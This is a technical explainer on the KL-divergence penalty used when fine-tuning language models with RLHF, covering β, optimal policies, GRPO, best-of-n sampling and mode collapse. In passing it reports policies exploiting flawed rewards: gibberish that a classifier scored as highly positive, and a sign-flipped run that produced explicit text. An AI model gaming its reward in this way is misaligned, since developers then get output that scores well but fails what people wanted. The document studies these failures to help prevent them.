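# Setting and tuning the KL-divergence constraint when fine-tuning a language model from a reference policy

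## Fine-tuning against a learned reward, and the reference policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. Developers collect human judgements of the model's responses, fit a second model to predict those judgements, and then train the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Because the predictions are imperfect, enough of this training produces poor text that still scores highly. Developers usually guard against this by penalizing the language model for moving away from a fixed earlier version of itself, called the reference policy. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, multiplied by a coefficient, β.

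### The model as a policy, and how it gets its reward

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1 \dots y_{t-1})$$

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each situation a probability distribution over actions. Here the prompt is the situation and the response is the action, so the language model is the policy $\pi$. Each episode consists of one prompt, one response, and one reward.

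In RLHF, the reward comes from a three-step procedure. InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI made from GPT-3, is a well-documented example. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, began with supervised fine-tuning. They trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts to imitate good responses written by contractors.

Next came the reward model. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. The team then trained a network to give a single score $r(x,y)$ to any prompt and response, using every pair in each ranking. If $y_w$ is the response that the contractor preferred and $y_l$ the other, the loss on that pair is

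$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of one point between two responses therefore amounts to a prediction that people will prefer the higher-scoring one 73% of the time, and a gap of three points to a prediction of 95%. Only gaps matter. Adding ten to every score would leave the loss unchanged, so the zero point is a convention (the team set it so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero).

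In a cross-validation test, the InstructGPT reward models picked the preferred response 72.4% of the time for the groups of contractors whose rankings they were trained on, and 69.6% of the time for a held-out group. Contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. These accuracies are respectable, but they leave plenty of room for systematic error, and they were measured on ordinary responses.

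In the last step, policy optimisation, the model from supervised fine-tuning generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts for this step, none with a human label. During this step, human judgement affects the policy only through the reward model.

The model from supervised fine-tuning thus has three roles. Training starts from it. It produced most of the responses that the contractors compared, so the reward model has the most training data on text like those responses. A frozen copy of it is the usual reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

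### KL divergence, computed once

The KL divergence of the policy from the reference is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the log of the policy's probability divided by the reference's:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference gives each a probability of 0.5, and after some training the policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. Then

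$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = 0.9 \log\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \log\frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368 \text{ nats}$$

Averaging over the reference's responses instead, with the ratio upside down, gives a different answer:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi) = 0.5 \log\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \log\frac{0.5}{0.1} = -0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 \text{ nats}$$

KL divergence is not a true distance, because its value can change when the two distributions are swapped. People call it "KL distance" anyway, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 10*, a set of course slides on post-training, and this does no harm as long as the direction is clear. RLHF uses KL(policy ‖ reference), with samples from the policy.

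Two extreme cases show how the choice of direction matters. If the policy stops producing B altogether, the divergence in the RLHF direction is only $\log 2$, or 0.693 nats. In the other direction it is infinite, because the reference still produces B half the time and the policy assigns it no probability. If the policy instead gives a probability of 0.1 to a bizarre third response, C, that the reference would produce once in a million tries, and splits the rest evenly between A and B, the divergence is about 1.06 nats in the RLHF direction and about 0.11 in the other.

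The KL direction used in RLHF therefore penalizes a policy heavily for producing text that is very unlikely under the reference, and fairly lightly for no longer producing text that is likely under it. Lambert gives the standard names, "mode-seeking" for this direction and "mass-covering" for the other. The RLHF direction seems well suited to guarding against a reward model's mistakes, since the worry is strange text with an undeserved high score. It protects variety less well. If a policy keeps only a subset of the reference's responses, with their relative probabilities unchanged, its KL divergence from the reference is $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the share of the reference's probability in that subset. Discarding 99% of the reference's probability in this way gives a divergence of only 4.6 nats.

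### Why longer responses cost more

The probability of a response is a product over tokens, and the log of a product is a sum. The log-ratio for a whole response is therefore the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens:

$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_1 \dots y_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_1 \dots y_{t-1})}$$

A single sampled token's log-ratio is negative when the policy assigns that token a lower probability than the reference does. Averaged over the policy's own samples, however, each position contributes zero or more to the divergence, so extra tokens cannot lower it.

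A figure for total divergence means little without the length of the responses. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of GPT-2 to continue passages of fiction in a particular style. They aimed for a divergence of 6 nats when the style was vivid description and 10 nats when it was positive sentiment. The continuations were 24 tokens long, so these targets work out to about 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token. At 0.25 nats per token, a 500-token answer would have a total divergence of 125 nats, about twenty times the 6-nat target, with the same divergence per token.

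### The objective

Policy optimisation with the penalty maximises expected reward minus β times the divergence:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

where both averages run over the training prompts $x$, and the first also runs over the policy's responses $y$. In code, the penalty usually goes into the reward itself. Ziegler and colleagues trained on

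$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

which has the same average.

In the example with A and B, suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0. Moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1) raises the expected reward by 0.4, from 0.5 to 0.9, but adds a KL penalty of 0.368β. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.037, far less than the gain. At β = 2 it is 0.736, so staying at (0.5, 0.5) would be better than making this move. In the modified reward, A loses 0.588β because it is now more likely than under the reference, and B gains 1.609β because it is now less likely.

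The coefficient β sets the penalty for each nat of divergence from the reference policy, but it does not fix the total divergence. That also depends on the rewards available and on how training goes. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds could finish at quite different divergences. In their style experiments, they therefore adjusted β during training to reach a chosen divergence. The policy that exactly maximises the objective for a given β has a simple closed form, which makes the relationship between β and divergence precise.

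### What the penalty is for

Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty, and they are worth taking separately because they can come apart.

One is that it acts as an entropy bonus, entropy being a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The algebra is short:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \underbrace{-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log \pi(y \mid x)]}_{\text{entropy of the policy}} + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$$

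The first term rewards variety, and the second rewards text to which the reference assigns high probability. In the two-response example, the terms are 0.325 and −0.693, which add up to −0.368.

The penalty is also meant to keep the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. A reward model learns from a limited sample of text, and its scores elsewhere are extrapolation. Stiennon and colleagues, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), likewise penalise divergence from their supervised model to keep the policy's summaries from becoming too different from those the reward model saw in training. This guards against overoptimisation, where the score keeps rising while true quality falls. Another defence is to retrain the reward model during fine-tuning on fresh human comparisons of the policy's current output, which moves the valid range along with the policy. Ziegler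 and colleagues also tried this and found that it was important for summarisation, made little difference for the style tasks, and was a considerable nuisance to run.

The last reason is coherence, which the penalty encourages when the reward doesn't. In the style tasks, people judged only whether a continuation was happy or vivid, not whether it was grammatical or relevant to the passage. The team relied on the reference policy for grammar and relevance.

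They also trained a policy without the penalty, using as a test reward a classifier that had learned to tell positive product reviews from negative ones. The policy responded to three quite different passages with the same string, which includes "These These These sound flowed instantly". The classifier rated the policy's output 99.97% positive on average. When they added only an entropy bonus, with no pull towards the reference, the words became more varied, but the text was still gibberish and the average score was the same. This is good evidence that the text is kept readable by the penalty's other term, which favours text to which the reference assigns high probability, rather than by the entropy term.

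However, the KL penalty guarantees only that the text stays readable, and it does not correct a faulty reward. During the same project, a coding error flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so training still pulled towards natural language. The contractors had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations. With the reward reversed, the policy learned to write only such continuations, in fluent English, whatever the opening passage. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after the run had finished.

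### Where the idea came from

The penalty is older than RLHF for language models. It comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which a system maximises reward minus a penalty for deviating from some default behaviour. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) brought KL control to pretrained sequence models. They trained a recurrent network on existing data, froze a copy, and used reinforcement learning to improve a second copy while penalising its divergence from the frozen one. They used this method to generate melodies, with rules of music theory as the reward, and strings that encode drug-like molecules. Their objective was $\mathbb{E}[r]/c - \mathrm{KL}$, which is the objective above divided by β, with β written as $c$. They included the penalty because hand-written rewards are often incomplete, and a network trained only to maximise them will overwrite what it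 learned from data.

Three years later, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) applied the method to chatbots in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. Their system learned from a fixed set of recorded conversations, with rewards based on signals such as the user's sentiment and the length of the chat. It could not try new replies during training, so if it overestimated the reward for an untested reply, nothing would correct the error. Penalising divergence from a pretrained model kept it close to replies for which there was data.

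Learning the reward from human comparisons came from a separate line of work. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues had people compare short clips of an agent's behaviour in simulated robotics and Atari games, then fitted a reward function to their choices. Ziegler and colleagues combined the two lines and applied them to a large pretrained language model.

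### The other limit, on each update

RLHF code often contains a second restraint on the policy, which is easy to mistake for the KL constraint. All three of the OpenAI projects above use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). PPO samples a batch of responses and then takes several gradient steps on it. Each step makes the batch less representative of the current policy, so PPO limits how far one batch can move the policy. The limit applies to $\pi / \pi_{\text{old}}$, the ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy before the update. Once this ratio has moved outside a band, typically 0.8 to 1.2, in the direction the batch favours, moving it further does not improve the objective. This clipping is important for stability. On seven simulated robot tasks,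 PPO's average normalised score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no limit.

PPO limits each update relative to $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the policy from one batch ago, which is replaced at the next batch. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.001 under the reference and each update raises it by 20%, which is within PPO's band. After thirty updates its probability is about 0.24. PPO's limit allows this, but the reference penalty discourages it, because the log-ratio to the reference for that token has reached 5.5 nats.

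The reference penalty can also apply when clipping has no effect. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that if a developer takes only one gradient step per batch, the new and old policies are identical at that step, so the ratio is exactly 1 and clipping never applies.

The notation adds to the confusion, because Schulman and colleagues also used β for the coefficient in a version of PPO that replaced clipping with a KL penalty. Their β multiplies $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which compares the policy with its previous version instead of a fixed reference and takes the divergence in the opposite direction. This version did somewhat worse than clipping on the robot tasks, but that result has no bearing on whether a penalty towards a fixed reference is a good idea.

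## How the coefficient determines the divergence

The objective with β in it is a penalty: the developer fixes β, trains, and accepts whatever divergence results. The developer could instead impose a constraint, which means fixing a KL budget Δ, in nats, and looking for the highest expected reward that fits inside it:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big] \le \Delta$$

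Lambert notes that a lot of RLHF research is about how to spend such a budget. For an ideal optimiser, the penalty and the constraint lead to the same policies. The usual way to solve a constrained problem is to subtract a multiplier times the overspend, here $\beta(\mathrm{KL}-\Delta)$, from the quantity to be maximised. Since βΔ doesn't depend on the policy, what remains to maximise is the penalty objective, and β is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give the condition for this to work: the problem is convex, and the reference policy itself satisfies the constraint with room to spare. Every budget then has a matching β. (If the budget is so large that the highest-scoring policy fits inside it, the matching β is zero.)

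A KL constraint can limit the divergence averaged over prompts or the divergence on each prompt. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) constrains the average, which corresponds to a single β. The policy then moves further on prompts where the reward model assigns very different rewards to different responses, and hardly at all where it assigns them equal rewards. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian et al., 2024) sets the same limit for every prompt, which requires a different β for each. Standard RLHF code uses one β, so a reported divergence of 10 nats may average many prompts near zero with a few far above 10.

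### The optimal policy

For a given β, the policy that maximises the penalised objective is the reference, reweighted by the exponential of reward over β:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. There is a short proof, which Zhang (2026) states as a lemma in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*. Rearranging the formula gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting that for the reward in the objective gives, for any policy π,

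$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the unique maximum. Maximising the penalised reward therefore means matching π*, which the reward, the reference policy and β determine before training starts.

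For the prompt with two responses, the reference produces A and B equally often, and the reward model scores them 1 and 0. The optimal odds of A over B are $e^{1/\beta}$. At β = 2, the optimal policy gives A a probability of 0.62, and the divergence is 0.03 nats. At β = 0.455, it gives A a probability of 0.9, and the divergence is 0.368 nats. At β = 0.1, it produces A 99.995% of the time, and the divergence is 0.693 nats, approximately log 2.

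A response with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability at any β, but a rare response can become common if its reward is high enough. To make a one-in-a-million response as probable as a one-in-ten response, the reward model has to score it higher by $\beta \log 10^5$, or 11.5β. At β = 0.1 that is 1.15 points, a gap at which the reward model predicts that people would prefer the rare response 76% of the time. A modest scoring error can therefore make the rare response as probable as the common one.

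### From β to nats

The formula for π* also gives the divergence. Write λ for 1/β, and for a single prompt let

$$\psi(\lambda) = \log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\lambda r(x,y)}\big]$$

which is just log Z. Taking the log of the optimal policy gives $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \lambda r - \psi(\lambda)$. The KL divergence is the average of this over the optimal policy's own responses, so it needs the average reward under π*. Differentiating ψ supplies it:

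$$\psi'(\lambda) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r\,e^{\lambda r}]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{\lambda r}]} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]$$

Therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \lambda\,\psi'(\lambda) - \psi(\lambda)$$

Every term on the right-hand side is an average over the reference policy's responses, so a developer can estimate the whole curve from reference samples before training. For a set of prompts, the overall curve is the average of the single-prompt curves.

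The second derivative of ψ is the variance of the reward under π*. Differentiating the divergence with respect to λ leaves $\lambda\psi''(\lambda)$, and since λ = 1/β, the slope in β is

$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{KL}}{d\beta} = -\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi^*}(r)}{\beta^3}$$

So raising β lowers the divergence unless all responses have the same reward. The β³ makes the divergence very sensitive to β when β is small, as long as the policy still produces responses with different scores. Once all its responses score the same, the variance is zero, and the divergence stays at its ceiling even if β is lowered further. This ceiling is log(1/p), where p is the reference's total probability of giving a top-scoring response. For A and B, the ceiling is log 2. For a maths problem that the reference solves once in a thousand tries, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the ceiling is 6.9 nats.

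Expected reward changes with λ at the rate $\psi''$ and divergence at the rate $\lambda\psi''$. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 1/λ, or β, so at the optimum β is the marginal increase in expected reward per additional nat of divergence.

The total gain in reward has an exact formula too. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that it equals β times the sum of the divergences in both directions:

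$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] = \beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi^*)\big]$$

For the move to (0.9, 0.1), the two divergences add up to 0.879 nats. Multiplying this sum by 0.455 gives the rise in expected reward, 0.4.

### The Gaussian case

Suppose that, for some prompt, the scores of the reference's responses follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then $\psi(\lambda) = \lambda\mu + \lambda^2\sigma^2/2$, and the formulas reduce to

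$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2}, \qquad \text{reward gain} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\beta} = \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

Under the optimal policy the scores are still Gaussian with the same spread, and only their mean has moved. Doubling the gain takes four times the divergence. For σ = 1:

| β | Divergence (nats) | Reward gain (σ) | Share of reference responses scoring at least this far above the mean |
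|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 0.2 | 12.5 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 0.1 | 50 | 10 | about 1 in 10²³ |

Mroueh proves that σ√(2·KL) is an upper limit on the gain for any policy, however a developer obtains it, if the reward under the reference is sub-Gaussian, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. (This σ can be larger than the reward's actual standard deviation.) The gain can exceed this limit only if the reward has heavier tails under the reference, in which case the bound includes an additional term proportional to the divergence.

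The last row of the table doesn't predict what happens at β = 0.1, because an average score ten standard deviations up requires the reference to have a Gaussian tail that far out, and real rewards reach their limit well before that. For A and B, σ is 0.5, so at β = 0.1 the Gaussian formula gives 12.5 nats and a gain of 2.5, but the reward can't rise by more than 0.5 and the true divergence is 0.693 nats. A learned reward model has no fixed maximum, as Mroueh points out, since its last layer is linear. But if its training data came from the reference, they contain no response nearly as rare as one in 10²³, so any score the model gives such a response is extrapolation.

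Training also tends to stop before it reaches the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues found quite different divergences in runs that differed only in their random seed. Because the optimal policy for a given β is unique, at most one of those runs can have reached it. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) write in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* that developers rarely train language models to convergence, so the policy usually stays fairly close to its starting point even without a penalty. PPO's limit on each update also makes the divergence from the initial policy grow much more slowly, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). At β = 0 the formula puts all the probability on the top-scoring responses, but the policy an actual run produces depends largely on when training is stopped.

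The formula correctly predicts the direction of the effect in practice. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) compared PPO runs with different penalty weights and found that the looser the penalty, the higher the reward and the larger the deviation from the original policy. But the formula can't predict how many nats of divergence a finite run will reach.

### Why β needs a reward scale

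The optimal policy depends on the reward and β only through r/β. Multiplying every reward by c therefore has the same effect as dividing β by c:

$$c\,r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} = c\left(r - \frac{\beta}{c}\,\mathrm{KL}\right)$$

In the Gaussian case, multiplying the rewards by ten multiplies the divergence by a hundred at the same β. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt doesn't change the divergence, because $Z(x)$ cancels it. Knowing that β = 0.1 is therefore of little use without knowing how widely the rewards are spread. A reward model trained on comparisons has a natural unit, since a one-point gap predicts a 73% preference. But the spread of its scores depends on how confident its predictions are, so two reward models that rank responses in the same order can need different values of β for the same divergence.

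Ziegler and colleagues dealt with this by rescaling their reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the reference's responses to the training prompts, so their β is in standard deviations of reward per nat. This makes different reward models easier to compare, though it doesn't quite make σ equal to 1 in the formulas above. The variance over a whole dataset includes differences between prompts, because some prompts get higher scores whatever the response. Those differences don't affect the optimal policy. If they account for half the variance, the average variance within a prompt is 0.5, and the Gaussian formula gives 25 nats at β = 0.1 instead of 50.

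Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning models, normalises within each prompt. It samples a group of responses to the prompt, scores them, and gives each one an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is the response's own score, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. The advantage takes the reward's place in the objective. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) classes this with dataset-wide normalisation, as two ways of anchoring the reward scale. They have quite different consequences for β, however. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, point out that the advantages stay the same if someone shifts or rescales the rewards, so the factor c drops out altogether. In large groups, GRPO in effect divides each prompt's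 rewards by their standard deviation under the current policy.

Dividing the reward by a standard deviation s has the same effect as multiplying β by s, so GRPO's effective penalty differs from prompt to prompt and changes during training. Suppose β is 0.04, the default in Hugging Face's TRL library when Vojnovic and Yun wrote, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. On a prompt that the policy gets right half the time, s is 0.5, so the effective coefficient is 0.02 relative to the original reward. Once the policy gets it right 99% of the time, s is about 0.1 and the effective coefficient is about 0.004. The penalty is therefore weakest relative to the reward on prompts where the responses' rewards differ least. With a learned reward model, those differences may be mostly noise. In a group of two, the better response gets +1 and the worse one −1, whether their scores differ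 by 0.01 or by 10.

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) interprets the division as an adaptive step size. This is right without a penalty, because the division then only changes how strongly each prompt's gradient counts. With a penalty, it also changes the trade-off between reward and divergence on each prompt, so GRPO doesn't converge to the exponential reweighting above. Vojnovic and Yun find a second reason for this. GRPO's penalty term has the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the divergence in the opposite direction. If a developer drops the division and uses the ordinary KL penalty, the exponential formula applies again.

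### Best-of-n sampling

A developer can also raise the reward without training by using best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the reference and keeps the one with the highest score. This method has no β, and n determines the divergence.

To see how, replace each response's score by its percentile u among the reference's responses. Under the reference, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of n independent draws has density $n u^{n-1}$, so the log-ratio of the new distribution to the old is $\log n + (n-1)\log u$. The average of log u for the winning response is −1/n, which gives

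$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This comes to 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 8.2 for n = 10,000. The formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though researchers had long treated it as exact. The derivation assumes that no two draws tie, but a model with few plausible answers will often give the same one twice. For A and B, the best of 16 is almost always A, and the true divergence is 0.693 nats instead of 1.84. The formula is very accurate when every response is improbable, as with long free-form text. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the error at n = 16 is less than 0.0005 nats.

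Best-of-n gains a lot of reward for its divergence. With Gaussian rewards, the best of 16 samples scores 1.77σ above the mean on average, while the most any policy could gain at the same divergence, 1.84 nats, is 1.92σ. Yang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting where tokens are independent and the reward is a sum over tokens, best-of-n and the optimal policy become equivalent as responses get longer. They also show that any policy that nearly matches the optimal policy's reward within the same divergence budget must have a similar distribution.

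Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared trained models with the optimal curve, using a 1-billion-parameter model for summarisation and a 7-billion-parameter model for giving safe responses to harmful prompts. Best-of-n stayed on or near the curve. PPO, GRPO and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, got substantially less reward for the same divergence, even though the team searched widely over these methods' settings and reported the best runs. The team did not establish the cause, but suggested that too few samples per prompt or poorly calibrated rewards might be responsible. A developer using one of these methods will therefore overestimate the reward if they assume it is optimal for the measured divergence.

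Best-of-n requires too many samples to reach high divergences. The team needed almost 10,000 samples per prompt to get near the high-divergence end of the curve, and reaching 50 nats would take about 10²². The method can therefore explore only the first few nats, while reinforcement learning can reach much higher divergences.

### The optimal policy as a Bayesian posterior

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, in which the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the whole procedure should be understood this way. The reference policy is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the likelihood, representing the evidence from the reward, and π* is the posterior. Training then amounts to variational inference, which approximates a posterior by minimising a KL divergence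 to it. That divergence is KL(π ‖ π*), from the proof above, not the penalty KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Without the penalty, the policy that maximises expected reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or shares it among several if they tie. Better exploration or a perfect reward model wouldn't prevent this. Even if one response really is the best, a model that can produce only that response has lost its variety and any useful measure of its own uncertainty. One view is therefore that the penalty is part of the goal, which is to update the reference policy's distribution rather than to find the best response.

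In the Bayesian reading, fine-tuning can fail in two ways. The target posterior may be wrong because the reward misrepresents what people want, or training may not get close to the target. More compute can help only with the second problem.

The Bayesian account is less helpful for choosing β, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. Bayes' rule doesn't determine how much evidence a point of reward should count as. Since $e^{r/0.1}$ is $e^{r}$ raised to the tenth power, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 treats the reward model's score as ten independent pieces of evidence, when it is really one piece with the same errors each time. Korbak and colleagues also say that their account doesn't explain why reward during RLHF rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence, which Bai and colleagues had reported earlier that year. The Gaussian calculation gives that relationship for optimal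 policies, but not for partly trained ones.

### When the optimal policy is itself narrow

If training is an attempt to match π*, one ought to ask whether π* is a distribution that anyone would want. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, a paper that appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, argue that under common settings it isn't, because it concentrates on a few responses. Their main tool is the ratio of two responses' optimal probabilities, in which $Z(x)$ cancels:

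$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, the optimal policy makes the higher-reward response $e^{100}$ (about 10⁴³) times more probable than the other, so it effectively never produces the lower-reward one. No reward model is accurate enough to justify such a large ratio.

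Now suppose the rewards are equal, as they are for two correct answers under a verifiable reward. The last term is zero, so the ratio is the same as under the reference, whatever β is. If one correct method is a thousand times as likely as another under the reference, it is also a thousand times as likely under the optimal policy, even when the penalty is weak.

When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β determines which response is more likely under the tuned policy. In one of the paper's simulations, the reference policy gave a response with reward 0.75 a log-probability 1.9 nats higher than that of a response with reward 1.0. By the formula, the more likely response should switch at β = 0.25/1.9, or about 0.13. In the simulation, it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

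This qualifies the usual description of the RLHF direction of KL divergence as "mode-seeking". That description applies to a model that is too simple to match its target and can cover only part of it. A flexible model can match a target with several peaks using either direction, so the number of peaks it learns depends first on the target. GX-Chen and colleagues also derive the optimal policy for a penalty in the opposite direction. This policy has a different formula, but it can also concentrate on one response or cover several, depending on β.

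The argument is mathematically correct, but "designed to mode collapse" overstates what it proves for equal rewards. In that case, the optimal policy preserves the reference's relative probabilities among correct answers, so it is narrow only if the reference already favoured a few of them. GX-Chen and colleagues apply a stricter standard, under which every high-reward response should have a high probability. Nicolicioiu and colleagues start from the same formula but treat the preserved ratios as an advantage of reinforcement learning. In their toy problem with two equally rewarded regions, GRPO kept both for every β above zero. They attribute the loss of variety in ordinary reinforcement learning to the optimisation process.

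GX-Chen and colleagues' own experiment suggests that optimisation plays a part in collapse. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for each. Across several values of β and several seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single answer. Most collapsed to 1, which was more likely under the reference policy, but a few collapsed to 2. The optimal policy can't explain those few, because with equal rewards it never gives the higher probability to the answer that is less likely under the reference.

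*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places the pressure in the maximisation of expected reward, which the KL penalty merely opposes and only does so well with careful tuning. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of that outcome. GX-Chen and colleagues instead change the reward so that the optimal policy has the shape they want. They choose a threshold τ for a good response, and among the responses above it they pick the one that the reference finds most likely, z, as an anchor. Every response y above the threshold then gets the reward

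$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\,\big(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$$

and responses below it keep their own. Putting this into the formula for π* cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, so all the good responses become equally probable. The method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), takes only a couple of extra lines of code.

With MARA, many runs on the 1-or-2 task produced both answers about equally often. The results on open-ended chat prompts were more modest. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with MARA and the usual KL direction scored 1.45 on a second reward model not used in training, against 1.32 for GRPO, with standard errors of about 0.1 on each. With the opposite KL direction, it scored 1.60. The number of distinct kinds of answer rose from 3.96 with GRPO to 4.14 with the usual direction and 4.62 with the opposite one, but a measure of variety in meaning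 didn't improve.

MARA achieves this by cancelling the reference's preferences among all responses above the threshold. Those preferences would otherwise make strange text with an undeserved high score less probable. Under MARA's target, gibberish that the reward model wrongly scores above the threshold is as probable as a fluent answer that deserves its score. This may be a reasonable trade-off for variety when the reward checks answers mechanically and reliably. With a learned reward model, it removes the penalty's protection among the highest-scoring responses, where overoptimisation is harmful.

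## Measuring the divergence from prompts without labels

A finite training run can end far from the optimal policy, so a developer has to measure how far the policy has moved from the reference to know the distance. The measurement requires no preference labels, correct answers or rewards, because KL divergence compares two distributions over responses, and anyone who has both models can compute the probability of any response under each.

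Lambert gives the steps in code. The policy generates a response to each prompt, and the code adds up the log-probabilities that the policy and the reference each assign to the response's tokens. The policy's total minus the reference's is the log-ratio for that response. Averaging the log-ratio over many prompts and responses gives an estimate of the divergence.

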